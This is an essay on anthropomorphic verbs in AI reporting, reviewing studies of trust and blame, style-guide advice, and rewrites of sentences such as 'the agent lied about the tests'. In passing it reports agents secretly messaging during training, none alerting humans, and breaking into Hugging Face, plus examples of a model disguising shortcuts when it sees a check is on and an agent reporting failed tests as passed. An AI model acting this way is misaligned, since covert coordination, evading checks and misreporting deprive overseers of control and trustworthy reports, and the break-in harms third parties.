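Shevlin counters the critics by arguing that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He writes that people who think of these systems only as tools will take them to be far more inert, passive and dumb than they are. Roon similarly thinks that a mental picture of "guys living in computers" is better preparation for the future than avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs.

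An earlier episode at OpenAI illustrates the danger. Patel reports that agents had already used the software store for messages during training, and that by 4 July there were so many messages that it crashed. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had exploited, which also wiped the message board, but the staff responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise that the agents had been communicating. Within days other agents had started a new board. Someone who sees only a faulty program will repair it without asking what the agents were using it for, and so won't expect them to look for a replacement. But the staff may have missed the messages for reasons unrelated to how they thought about agents.

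People can also underestimate agents by imagining them as too human. Before he learned what the investigators had found, Patel doubted that an AI would start a conspiracy over a test score, because it would be more sensible to accept a slightly worse result. He had also expected at least one agent to give the others away, but METR and Redwood found none that tried to alert a human. Patel and Cotra now think that agents trained together for a shared result could be far more cooperative than people, and Patel compares them to ants. Cheung recommends comparing agents with people to predict what they will do, without assuming that they are like people in every respect. Someone who follows that advice has reason to stop expecting informers among the agents, since 1,200 of them stayed silent, but can still ask what they are trying to do.

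## What do readers infer from these verbs, and whom do they blame?

News writers pair "AI" with verbs for mental states less often than the quarrel over the Hugging Face incident might suggest. Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows". According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026), the most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 cases, and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with only 32.

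Many of the 661 cases, such as "AI needs large amounts of data", are no more human-like than "the car needs gas". Others, such as "AI needs to be trained", express an obligation and are advice to people. A sentence such as "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person, and the researchers concluded that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree. Bender and Inie evidently judge "need" differently, since one of their examples of misleading language is a sentence about how much power AI systems need.

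The counts are hard to interpret on their own. Most of the 20 billion words are about something other than AI, so their total is a poor baseline for judging whether 661 is a small number. The search also covered only "AI" and "ChatGPT", whereas many of the disputed sentences have "the model", "the agents" or "Grok" as their subject. A search for mental verbs would also miss "evade", which isn't one.

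Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human-like language in research papers without relying on a list of verbs. Their method hides the word for the system in a sentence and has a small language model called RoBERTa estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

where P is the probability of each pronoun. Suppose the sentence is "The ___ misunderstood the question", and RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.1. The ratio is 6 and its logarithm is positive, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. An abstract counts if it contains at least one such sentence.

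Ibrahim and Cheng applied this method to 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They report that the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% to 40%, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. These levels fall outside the axis of their graph, which runs only from 12% to 30%, so the rise is safer to rely on than the exact figures. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts on language technology, the share grew from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest shares.

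Some of this growth may come from abstracts mentioning models more often, since one sentence is enough for an abstract to count. The score also reflects more than claims about minds. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "train" and "prompt", which describe what people do to a model. RoBERTa presumably gives "train" a high score because people also train athletes and apprentices. "Lie", "decide" and "evade" are not among the twenty most typical verbs.

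### Do people trust a product more if it "understands" them?

Counting words doesn't show how readers interpret them. In the experiment behind *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 954 people chose between imaginary products, such as two apps that recommend things or two drones. The researchers wrote two descriptions of each product, one with four or five human-like expressions and one with those expressions replaced. A restaurant-finding app, for instance, either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which product in a pair to describe in human-like wording and described the other in plainer wording.

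When participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. When they chose the one that would give its users better output, they also picked the human-like description 51% of the time. Chance could easily produce either result. With this many choices, a general preference of even three percentage points would probably have shown up.

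Words for thinking and knowing did slightly better, at about 53%, but almost all of that preference came from the first of two rounds. In that round, the words described apps for restaurants, investments, personal finances and email, and participants preferred the human-like wording in 56.5% of choices for their own use. In the second round, the researchers used the words for thinking on other products, and the preference disappeared. They now described the four apps with verbs of action such as "collects" and "picks", and participants still chose the human-like versions 55% of the time. The preference may therefore have had more to do with those apps than with the kind of verb.

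The closest verb to "decide" in the descriptions is "choose". In one version, a self-driving truck "always chooses the most optimal route", while in the other somebody always sends it along that route. In the first round, 94 people preferred the truck in the version with "chooses" and 81 preferred it in the other, a difference well within chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of "chooses", because the researchers changed several other expressions at the same time. Both versions kept the statement that the truck never gets tired or distracted.

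The participants had to pick one product from each pair, and some said they had chosen the one they disliked less. Others didn't realise that the plainer description was about AI. One person preferred a legal tool because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the description had called these "weighted networks".

Bender and Inie, two of the four researchers, still write in their 2026 essay that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". Their experiment gives little support to the first part of that claim. It doesn't refute it, because it measured quick choices between products that participants couldn't use, and months of using a real chatbot might affect people differently.

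Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied people's beliefs about language models instead of the wording used to describe them. They asked 410 American adults questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted participants' answers, they switched 58% of the time.

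They also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for states related to intelligence and 12 for states related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Rating intelligence ten points higher was associated with taking about three percentage points more advice, while higher ratings for experience were associated with taking somewhat less. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were not more willing to follow its advice (−0.10).

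Ratings for "deciding", one of the states on the list, went together with those for memory and knowing rather than with those for feelings. This fits the distinction between agency and experience. Readers who think that a model decides things but feels nothing might still overestimate how reliable it is. But Colombatto and colleagues gave everyone the same introduction to ChatGPT, so they did not test the effect of wording. Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may lead people to take its advice, or a general enthusiasm for technology may lead to both.

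### Credit and blame for a portrait

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait generated by a machine-learning program for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, a Paris collective, had selected, printed and marketed the picture. It had apparently used lightly modified code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received none of the money. Yet a spokesperson had described the portrait as having "entirely been realised by an algorithm".

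In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case to test how the description of an AI affects people's judgements. About 320 participants read a story about a similar AI-generated picture. Some read that the AI was a tool used by a human artist, and others read that it was an artist acting independently. In some versions the picture then sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it violated copyright and incurred a fine.

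Participants rated how responsible the AI was, and also four kinds of people:

- the artist, who used the learning program to produce the trained one
- the curator, who selected the picture and took it to auction
- the technologist, who created the learning program
- the crowd, whose work supplied the training material

People who had read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist more responsible, and the human artist less. If the groups were of about equal size, the test statistics imply fairly small effects, roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the AI and between 0.35 and 0.4 for the technologist and the human artist. The evidence for the AI effect is also weaker than reported. Epstein and colleagues give a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect) of 0.0004, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.005.

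Participants also divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people. After reading the story about an AI artist, they again gave the human artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. These differences were bigger, at about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, and were much the same whether the picture had brought in money or a fine.

Here, human-like language made the technologist seem more responsible and the user less so, although people who worry about such language often expect it to make everyone involved seem less responsible. This finding is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI both created the model and ran the test. Readers who think of OpenAI mainly as the technologist might blame it more after reading that its agents "decided" to attack, while readers who think of it as the user of a tool might blame it less.

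Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in more than wording. One described an AI acting independently, and the other described a tool in an artist's hands. Participants may have responded sensibly to what they took to be the facts, rather than being biased by the verbs. Similarly, readers will blame a rider less if a newspaper reports that the horse bolted than if it reports that the rider spurred it into a crowd, because the two reports describe different events. The participants were also users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so other people might respond differently.

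An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people can hold an AI more responsible without holding the humans involved less responsible. All participants read the same account of how the picture was made. Those who saw the AI as more human-like gave it a higher responsibility rating (4.75 on average, against 3.03). They also rated the technologist and the crowd as more responsible, and the artist as no less responsible.

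A more recent experiment, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, varied what a person had done instead of how the story described the AI. Participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore read about someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model adapted to the person's own earlier work, or with no model. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the adapted model. When the result was harmful, the type of model mostly made no difference to the blame. British participants blamed people more for a harmful text written with a model than for one written without.

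None of these researchers changed a single verb and kept everything else the same:

| Study | What differed between participants | What the researchers measured | "Lie", "decide" or "evade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* | Four or five expressions in each description | Which product people would trust | None of them, but "chooses" appears |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Their own beliefs about ChatGPT | Whether they took its advice | "Deciding", as a capacity to rate |
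| Epstein and colleagues, second experiment | The wording and the AI's apparent independence | Responsibility, prize money and fines | Not tested separately |
| *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* | Whether the person used a model, and which kind | Credit and blame for the person | Not tested separately |

Kneer tested "lie", but he asked when the verb applies, not what people infer from a report that contains it. So these experiments don't show how much of any effect comes from the three verbs themselves.

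### How Grok came to "apologise"

A case from early 2026 shows how human-like text can lead even professional readers to a false conclusion. People had been using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) reports that when Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". But the reporters also found a post on Grok's X account, signed "Grok", which expressed deep regret for one such image, spoke of "a failure in safeguards" and announced that xAI was reviewing the matter.

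Reuters included the post in its story, and other newsrooms adapted it. Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC wrote in its headline that Grok was fixing the lapses. The Guardian wrote below its headline that xAI was working to improve its systems, but xAI had issued no such statement. Grok had generated a "heartfelt apology" because a user asked for one. Reuters later amended its story.

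Readers of the headline "Grok apologised" didn't know that a user had requested the apology, and most of them would naturally have taken it as a sign that somebody at xAI had accepted fault. Another user could have requested a defiant refusal to apologise, and that text would have been just as poor a guide to the company's position. Someone could still defend the verb, since Grok had generated the image, and a child who mumbles "sorry" because his mother told him to has apologised. But the child's listeners can usually see that his mother is making him say it, while the headline's readers couldn't see the user's request.

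The Guardian's line was false even though it didn't describe software in human terms. Its subject was a company, and its verb was an ordinary one for what companies do. A rule against human verbs for chatbots would have ruled out Newsweek's headline but not the Guardian's line. The journalists needed to find out who had produced the text and why. "Grok generated an apology at a user's request" would have given readers both facts and made clear that the apology was hardly newsworthy.

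The first-person wording probably contributed to the mistake. Ball suggests that the journalists saw what they expected to see, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account. Bender and Inie write that chatbots output text that "no one is accountable for", which fits the post quite well, since evidently nobody at xAI had approved it. But the company is still accountable for running a program that posts such text under its product's name.

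Ball describes a similar mistake in a lawsuit. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training its Gemini model on copyrighted books, and they wrote in their complaint that Gemini "confirmed" that its details about a novel came from its training material. If an author suspected of plagiarism confirms that she has read a book, that is good evidence, because she is likely to remember. Ball points out that a model has no access to its training data after training, so it can't look up whether a book was in it. If Gemini reproduced a long passage of the novel word for word, that would be much better evidence than its statement.

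The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines about Grok, called such framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures". The headlines could have helped xAI by making it seem to have responded when it hadn't, but nobody seems to have asked readers whether they blamed the company less as a result.

### Do human-like verbs protect companies?

Molloy's complaint is part of a broader argument about accountability. According to Brookings, the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a law or policy can blur the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. Suppose a program gives a loan applicant a score of 430, and the bank has set the program to reject everyone below 500. "The AI rejected her application" leaves out the bank, which chose the threshold and can change it. People also choose the training data, the objective and where to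 use the program.

Bender and Inie recommend asking who is using a model and what for. They object to sentences in which the model acts alone and to words such as "co-write", which present a tool as a colleague. Olson borrows the author Steven Poole's term "unspeak" for words that build an argument into a description. In her view, calling OpenAI's agents a "civilization" is an example, because it leads readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that they exist.

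In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law writes that AI agents "don't go rogue" because only humans can. The scholar objects to the phrase mainly because it suggests that the agents were beyond the companies' control and that the companies could have done little about it. The scholar argues that computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective may try every option that nobody has ruled out.

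This is wrong as a claim about English, since people have long spoken of rogue elephants, and it doesn't fully explain the Hugging Face incident. The agents' instructions ruled out every method but one, so somebody had specified a limit, and the harder question is why nothing enforced it. But the scholar has a point about "rogue", which suggests that someone had proper control until the rogue broke away. A company with poor safeguards would be glad for readers to believe that.

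In the essay, the scholar also writes that OpenAI's agents "hacked" Hugging Face and describes software as pursuing options "to achieve its goal". Evidently the scholar doesn't think that every verb of action, or even every phrase about aims, excuses the company. In the column, Olson likewise describes OpenAI's agents as deceiving their human overseers.

The easiest reply to the argument that human-sounding verbs hide who is accountable is that writers can name the company, whichever verb they use. A reader of "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" knows at once which company to ask about. "The agents broke in" leaves the company out, but so does "The software gained access to the servers without permission", which sounds far less human.

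A critic may object, correctly, that naming the agents' owner doesn't tell readers what the owner did wrong. "OpenAI's agents broke in" doesn't tell them that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier, but changing the verb wouldn't tell them either. Brookings contrasts a system that "decided" with a company that "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations", and finds responsibility clearer in the second case. It is clearer mostly because the second description contains more facts. A writer could add the same facts and keep "decided": "The system decided to reject her, and the bank had deployed it knowing that it made such errors."

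Impersonal language can hide the people responsible just as well. "Hugging Face was breached" and "Safeguards were not applied" contain nothing human-like, and they don't identify who acted. Aune said that the passive in sentences such as "AI needs to be trained" shifts responsibility back to humans. It does imply that somebody should do the training, but readers don't learn who. Epstein and colleagues mention that a programmer can avoid responsibility by blaming a system's "unexpected behavior", a phrase that isn't specific to humans and could also describe a faulty boiler. Olson's list of misleading words includes "labs", which attributes nothing to software. She dislikes it because it makes commercial companies sound like institutions of pure science.

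An owner can still be liable for what an agent did, although the accountability argument also tends to assume otherwise. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless driving, just as an owner can for a dog's bite. Calling the agent "rogue" doesn't necessarily change this. Newspapers called Kweku Adoboli a "rogue trader" after he lost the bank UBS about $2.3 billion in 2011, but the British regulator fined UBS £29.7 million because its poor controls had allowed him to do it.

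The comparison with employees is limited because nobody can fine or imprison a language model. A court sent Adoboli to prison, so blaming him had some effect. If readers shift part of their blame from the company to the model, that part achieves nothing. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' study did something similar when the AI seemed more independent. They held the human artist less responsible, although they held the technologist more responsible.

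Brookings notes that many American state laws on AI already specify who must test, disclose and monitor, and a reporter's choice of verb doesn't change those duties. That choice could matter more before a law exists, when legislators are deciding whom to regulate and voters whom to blame.

Researchers could test whether the verb or the missing company name affects blame more by varying the two separately. One group would read that "OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face", and another that "OpenAI's software gained access to Hugging Face without permission". Two more groups would read the same sentences with "the software" in place of "OpenAI's software". Half the readers in each group would also learn about the earlier warning signs, and everyone would then rate how much OpenAI was to blame. If "broke into" lowered the ratings even when the sentence named OpenAI, the critics would be right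 about the verb. If only the missing name lowered them, the remedy would be to name the company. If the warning signs affected the ratings much more than either, a reporter with room for one more sentence should use it to describe them.

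## What is gained and lost when the verbs are replaced?

Editors and campaigners already advise writers to avoid human-like verbs, without waiting for such experiments. Some ask writers to explain the word, and others supply a replacement. A replacement can remove an unsupported claim about a model, but it can also remove facts that the original verb conveyed.

### Advice to journalists

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a Stylebook that many other newsrooms follow, and added its first guidance on AI in 2023. According to Meir's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, AP told journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and language that attributes human characteristics to them. It also told them to show how well a system performs, who makes money from it and whom it may harm, and to check what company representatives say about the power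 of their technology before quoting them. The 58th edition added an entry on "AI agent". In it, AP advises writers to explain the specific use of the technology, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026).

On 23 September 2026 AP went further in a post on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the objections. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident metaphysical claims. Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving. He said that people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied that AI systems clearly do think and understand.

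Shevlin's example doesn't help much, because readers of a film review know that the robot is fictional. Rozenshtein's objection is better, but AP could meet it without changing its advice. An editor can forbid reporters to call a suspect a murderer before the trial without claiming that he is innocent. Similarly, AP could say that reporters usually can't establish what an AI system wants, without taking a position on whether it can want anything.

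AP uses some of this language itself. In *AI*, a selection of AP Stylebook entries that predates the post, the entry on ChatGPT mentions how the program "settles on its responses" and "reaches conclusions", and the entry on machine learning mentions the "decisions" that systems generate. A reporter therefore can't easily tell which verbs the rule excludes. If AI systems want nothing, then "lied" and "decided to" are false of them, because both entail an intention. "Evaded" can still be true, although a cautious editor might delete it for attributing a human characteristic. AP gives more practical guidance on "hallucination", which writers may use if they describe it as a problem with technology that produces falsehoods or inaccurate information.

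Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* applies AP's advice to reports on the Hugging Face incident. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, describes a young relative who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Navaroli recommends asking experts and quotes AP's instruction to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and who could be affected.

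Her comparison makes "escaped containment" look silly, but it doesn't count against attributing aims to AI systems. She explains the child's success by good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and says she sums up AI companies' recent failures the same way. Motivation is one of the things AP says these systems don't have.

Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, that describing AI in terms of human intentions and emotions can exaggerate the threats from it. It can, but a writer can also understate them, for example by describing a break-in at another company as "the software produced undesirable output".

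Bender and Inie (2026) give the most detailed list of replacements in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They propose replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "answer" with "output", "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but think that having to stop and consider what the technology does is not necessarily bad.

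Two of their replacements distort the facts of the Hugging Face case. The first replaces "goal" with "success condition". Producing the right code was the only success condition, but that doesn't explain why the agents went to such lengths to get past an imaginary check of their methods. The second makes people the subject, as in "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students". That works for students, who did use it. But "OpenAI used its agents to break into Hugging Face" would be false, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the break-in. "OpenAI ran a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face" names the company without implying that it wanted this to happen.

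### Advice to researchers

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, advises researchers and the public to remind themselves repeatedly how these systems work. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he writes, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He considers some human-like language harmless, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this seriously enough to ask the watch to do better next time.

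This test gives an odd result for language models, because asking them to do better can work. Shanahan himself mentions that models improve on reasoning tasks when users tell them to "think step by step". So users who talk to a model as they would to a person haven't necessarily been misled, and may have found out what works.

He also separates the bare model, which only computes what text is likely to follow, from the larger system that engineers build around it. He thinks it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model, though one can say that it "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. In his view, a whole system could in principle have beliefs, but a simple chatbot doesn't, because it can't check its words against the world.

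Some readers took Shanahan to mean that chatbots are nothing but text predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he replies that he was asking when a word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. He adds that less caution is needed as a system gains access to images or web pages, the ability to run code, or a body. His earlier paper was stricter about robots controlled by language models, recommending as much caution with them as with chatbots.

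Shanahan's later view bears on the sentence "The agent knew that the tests had failed." He thinks "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and then acts differently. His example is checking whether a pot is full of water. An agent that runs the tests, reads "3 failed" and then changes the code does something similar, whereas a chatbot that has only the user's description can't check for itself.

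Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human-like terms are often useful, but they want researchers to question the assumptions behind them. Two of these assumptions are that a model must reason in ordinary language and that tests designed for people are the right tests for models. Changing the vocabulary wouldn't remove either. A laboratory that renamed reasoning "intermediate computation" could still test its models only with school exams.

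### Three sentences and four replacements

Writers who want to avoid "lied", "decided" or "evaded" can describe the mechanism, use a verb that reports only the result, add a qualifier such as "-like behaviour", or define a technical term.

The first sentence to rewrite is "The agent lied about the tests." The log shows that three tests failed, and the agent wrote in its report that all of them passed.

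| Replacement | New sentence | What it adds | What it drops or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic description | "The model computed probabilities for each piece of text, and the software assembled the sentence 'All tests pass'." | How the sentence came about | That the sentence was false |
| Verb of result | "The agent reported three failed tests as passed." | What was false | Whether the model had the right information, and whether it had an aim |
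| Qualifier | "The agent showed lying-like behaviour in its report." | A warning against taking "lying" literally | Which condition of lying is missing, and what the report got wrong |
| Defined term | "The agent's report was deceptive, meaning that it was false although the agent gave the right number when researchers asked." | Evidence that the information was available | Whether the agent aimed to mislead anyone |

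The mechanistic sentence would be just as true if every test had passed. Shanahan similarly points out that a model completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong in the same way as one about Frodo Baggins, so a description at that level doesn't distinguish fact from fiction. A user deciding whether to trust the repaired program needs to know whether the tests passed. If the reporter has seen only the log, the verb of result is the best choice, because it gives the user that information without implying anything about beliefs.

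The second sentence is "The agent decided to install a library."

| Replacement | New sentence | What it adds | What it drops or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic description | "The model generated an installation command, and the surrounding program ran it." | Where engineers could have blocked the step | Whether the agent had alternatives |
| Verb of result | "The agent installed a library." | Nothing, but it claims less | Whether the agent selected the library or was following an instruction |
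| Qualifier | "The agent showed decision-like behaviour and then installed a library." | A warning against taking "decision" literally | Whether it lacked options, reasons or a lasting plan |
| Defined term | "The agent selected the library, meaning that it switched to the other one when researchers swapped their speed figures." | Evidence that speed affected the choice | Whether the agent would keep to its choice if something got in the way |

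Writers often use "decided" only to mean that nobody had asked for the step. In that case, "The agent installed a library without being instructed to" is more exact than any of the four and not much longer.

The third sentence, "The model evaded the check," describes model C, the invented example whose developers trained it with the check turned on in half of the tasks.

| Replacement | New sentence | What it adds | What it drops or leaves unclear |
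|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic description | "The model generated code that rewrote a test, and the check catches only deletions." | Why the check failed | Whether the model would have done the same without the check |
| Verb of result | "The shortcut was not detected." | Nothing, but it suggests no aim | What was looking for the shortcut, and whether the check affected the model |
| Qualifier | "The model showed evasion-like behaviour." | Doubt about the word "evasion" | Whether the check missed anything |
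| Defined term | "The model evaded the check, meaning that it disguised 205 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks with the check on and 22 with it off." | A comparison that anyone can repeat | Whether the model represents the check or only reacts to a line in the log |

The qualifier "-like" does more harm here than in the other tables. "The model evaded the check" was already true in the weakest sense of "evade", and the qualifier casts doubt on the one undisputed fact, that the check missed the shortcut.

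A defined term conveys the most in all three tables, but somebody has to run the experiment first. Readers may also forget the definition and fall back on the ordinary meaning, as in the argument about fireflies. Putting the definition in the same sentence makes this less likely, and is worth the extra words if the sentence will appear in a headline or summary, where readers won't see a definition given elsewhere.

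### When a mechanistic description leaves out the pattern

Suppose that model C's developers have to decide whether to release it. An engineer tells them that the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, that training has adjusted its internal numbers, and that the check flagged 10 tasks in 1,000. All of this is true and would probably persuade them to go ahead. But they need to hear that model C disguises its shortcuts when the log shows that the check is on. Then they would know that the low count is worthless as evidence of safety, and that they should run the model without that line in the log and inspect its work another way.

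The useful sentence doesn't mention wanting or knowing. The engineer's account fails because it describes each run separately, while the developers need a comparison between runs. A writer can make that comparison in plain words, so avoiding human-like verbs doesn't by itself make people underestimate a system, which was Shevlin's worry. But "evaded" at least hints that the check had something to do with the behaviour, so a writer who removes the word should state the comparison instead.

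The same problem can arise with any mechanistic description, because the writer has to choose its level. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski ask why someone who insists that a model only predicts text doesn't go further and say that it only crunches numbers. They answer that "predicts text" is correct because developers train the model to do that. The phrase therefore conveys something that "crunches numbers" omits, and a still higher-level description may convey more. Shanahan seems to agree that such descriptions have practical value. He finds saying what ChatGPT "thinks" easier than saying that its weights "predispose it to emit the string XYZ", and useful for making sense of the conversation that follows.

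### When the verb claims more than anyone observed

The opposite fault is common in reports on what chatbots say about themselves. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, says that after X temporarily suspended Grok's account, Grok gave different explanations to different users who asked why. Elon Musk then posted that the suspension had been "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

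"Grok lied about its suspension" would claim too much, because nobody had evidence that Grok had access to the real reason. As with the invented citation, the varying answers suggest that it was making them up. "Grok explained its suspension" also claims too much, because it implies that Grok had access to the cause. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's wording, that Grok "produced inconsistent outputs", is accurate and gives readers a reason not to rely on any of those outputs.

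They also recommend "inconsistent outputs" as a general replacement for "The chatbot changed its mind", but it works less well there. Suppose a chatbot identifies a mushroom as edible, the user mentions that its gills are white, and the chatbot then warns against eating it. "Inconsistent outputs" makes the change look like a random fault, when the new information caused it. "The chatbot corrected its answer after the user described the gills" is more informative and still doesn't attribute a mind to the chatbot.

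Research papers can overclaim as headlines do. *Smuggling in a "Self"* compares "the model attempted to deceive its evaluators" with a report that graders scored certain outputs as deceptive. "Attempted" entails an aim, but the graders may have looked only at the text. Researchers could justify the stronger verb by showing, for instance, that the model changes its account to fit what each evaluator already knows. Without such a test, they should say what the graders saw and how they defined "deceptive".

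### When can a writer drop "-like"?

Some language model researchers prefer "deception-like behaviour" and "goal-like behaviour" as standard terms. A supporter argues that these terms let researchers discuss a dangerous pattern without first settling whether the model has a real goal, since they have to prevent the harm either way. This aim is reasonable and close to what Chalmers wanted from "quasi-".

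A critic replied that nobody describes a bird laying an egg as showing "egg-laying-like behaviour", and that a bomb that goes off has exploded. The critic argued that adding "-like" must become absurd at some point, and that supporters of the suffix should be able to say where. The supporter suggested that writers could drop it once someone has shown that the system is capable of what the word means, or once the system has a store of information that is hidden from observers, lasting, changeable and available to it later.

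Another participant thought that leading models already passed both tests, because they store facts and researchers have found internal activity that occurs when a model gives a false answer despite having the right one. The supporter replied that the standard was deliberately high, and admitted having no evidence that the wording changes how other people think.

The first test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the verb means. A model calculates or evades if it produces the right result, so those verbs never needed the suffix. To lie, it must also have the right information and perhaps an aim. Anyone who has worked out what a verb requires can state which of those conditions the evidence supports, so the suffix saves no work. The second test seems irrelevant to lying, since a patient who cannot form new memories can still lie about the cake in front of him.

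"Deception-like" may still be useful in an early report, when researchers have seen something odd but have not yet tested it. It is a poor final description because readers can't tell from it what has not been tested. A clearer description would be "false, and we have not tested whether the model had the right answer".

### Does English have neutral words for clever behaviour?

*Smuggling in a "Self"* argues that everyday English can't call something smart without implying a self, because until recently everything intelligent that people needed to describe had one. If that is right, replacing the verbs can't fully succeed. Like Cappelen and Dever, the essay also objects to the phrase "just predicting the next token", because it implies that we know there is nothing inside.

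English has more neutral words than the essay suggests, though the essay is partly right about the vocabulary. A chess program beats a champion, a navigation system finds a route, and a spam filter blocks a message. Speakers can say all of this literally without supposing that the system has a mind. Some neutral words even describe steady pursuit of a result. An autopilot corrects for the wind, and a missile homes in on a ship and follows it when it turns.

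Neutral replacements are hard to find when the behaviour depends on what others believe. No ordinary verb means "produced a false statement fitted to what this particular listener could still accept" without also meaning that someone intended it. A writer needs either a phrase about that long or a verb like "lie" with a note on the evidence. The essay supports keeping some purpose words anyway, because they help predict what a chess program will do. It also mentions that the law treats companies as persons for some purposes, although they have no inner life. It argues that a similar label for AI probably wouldn't help, since many people reason badly about companies too.

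### Questions to ask before choosing a verb

A writer with a deadline can't run an experiment, but can usually find out what others have done. Five questions cover most cases:

- What did anyone observe? It may be a log, a complete run, a single answer or only a company's summary. If the only evidence is a false answer, "false" is the right word.
- What did anyone test? "Lied" needs evidence that the model had the right information. "Evaded" in the strong sense needs runs with and without the check. If nobody has done the tests, the writer can say so in half a sentence.
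- Who or what is the subject? "The chatbot refused" may describe the model's own output, or a separate filter that blocked the answer before the user saw it.
- Who is responsible? The writer should name the people or the company that built the system, set the task and ran it, and say what they did or failed to do.
- What does the audience already believe? Security engineers will probably read "evaded" as "the check missed it". Readers who have only chatted with a model may picture a plan, so for them it helps to add "The researchers don't know whether the model was responding to the check."
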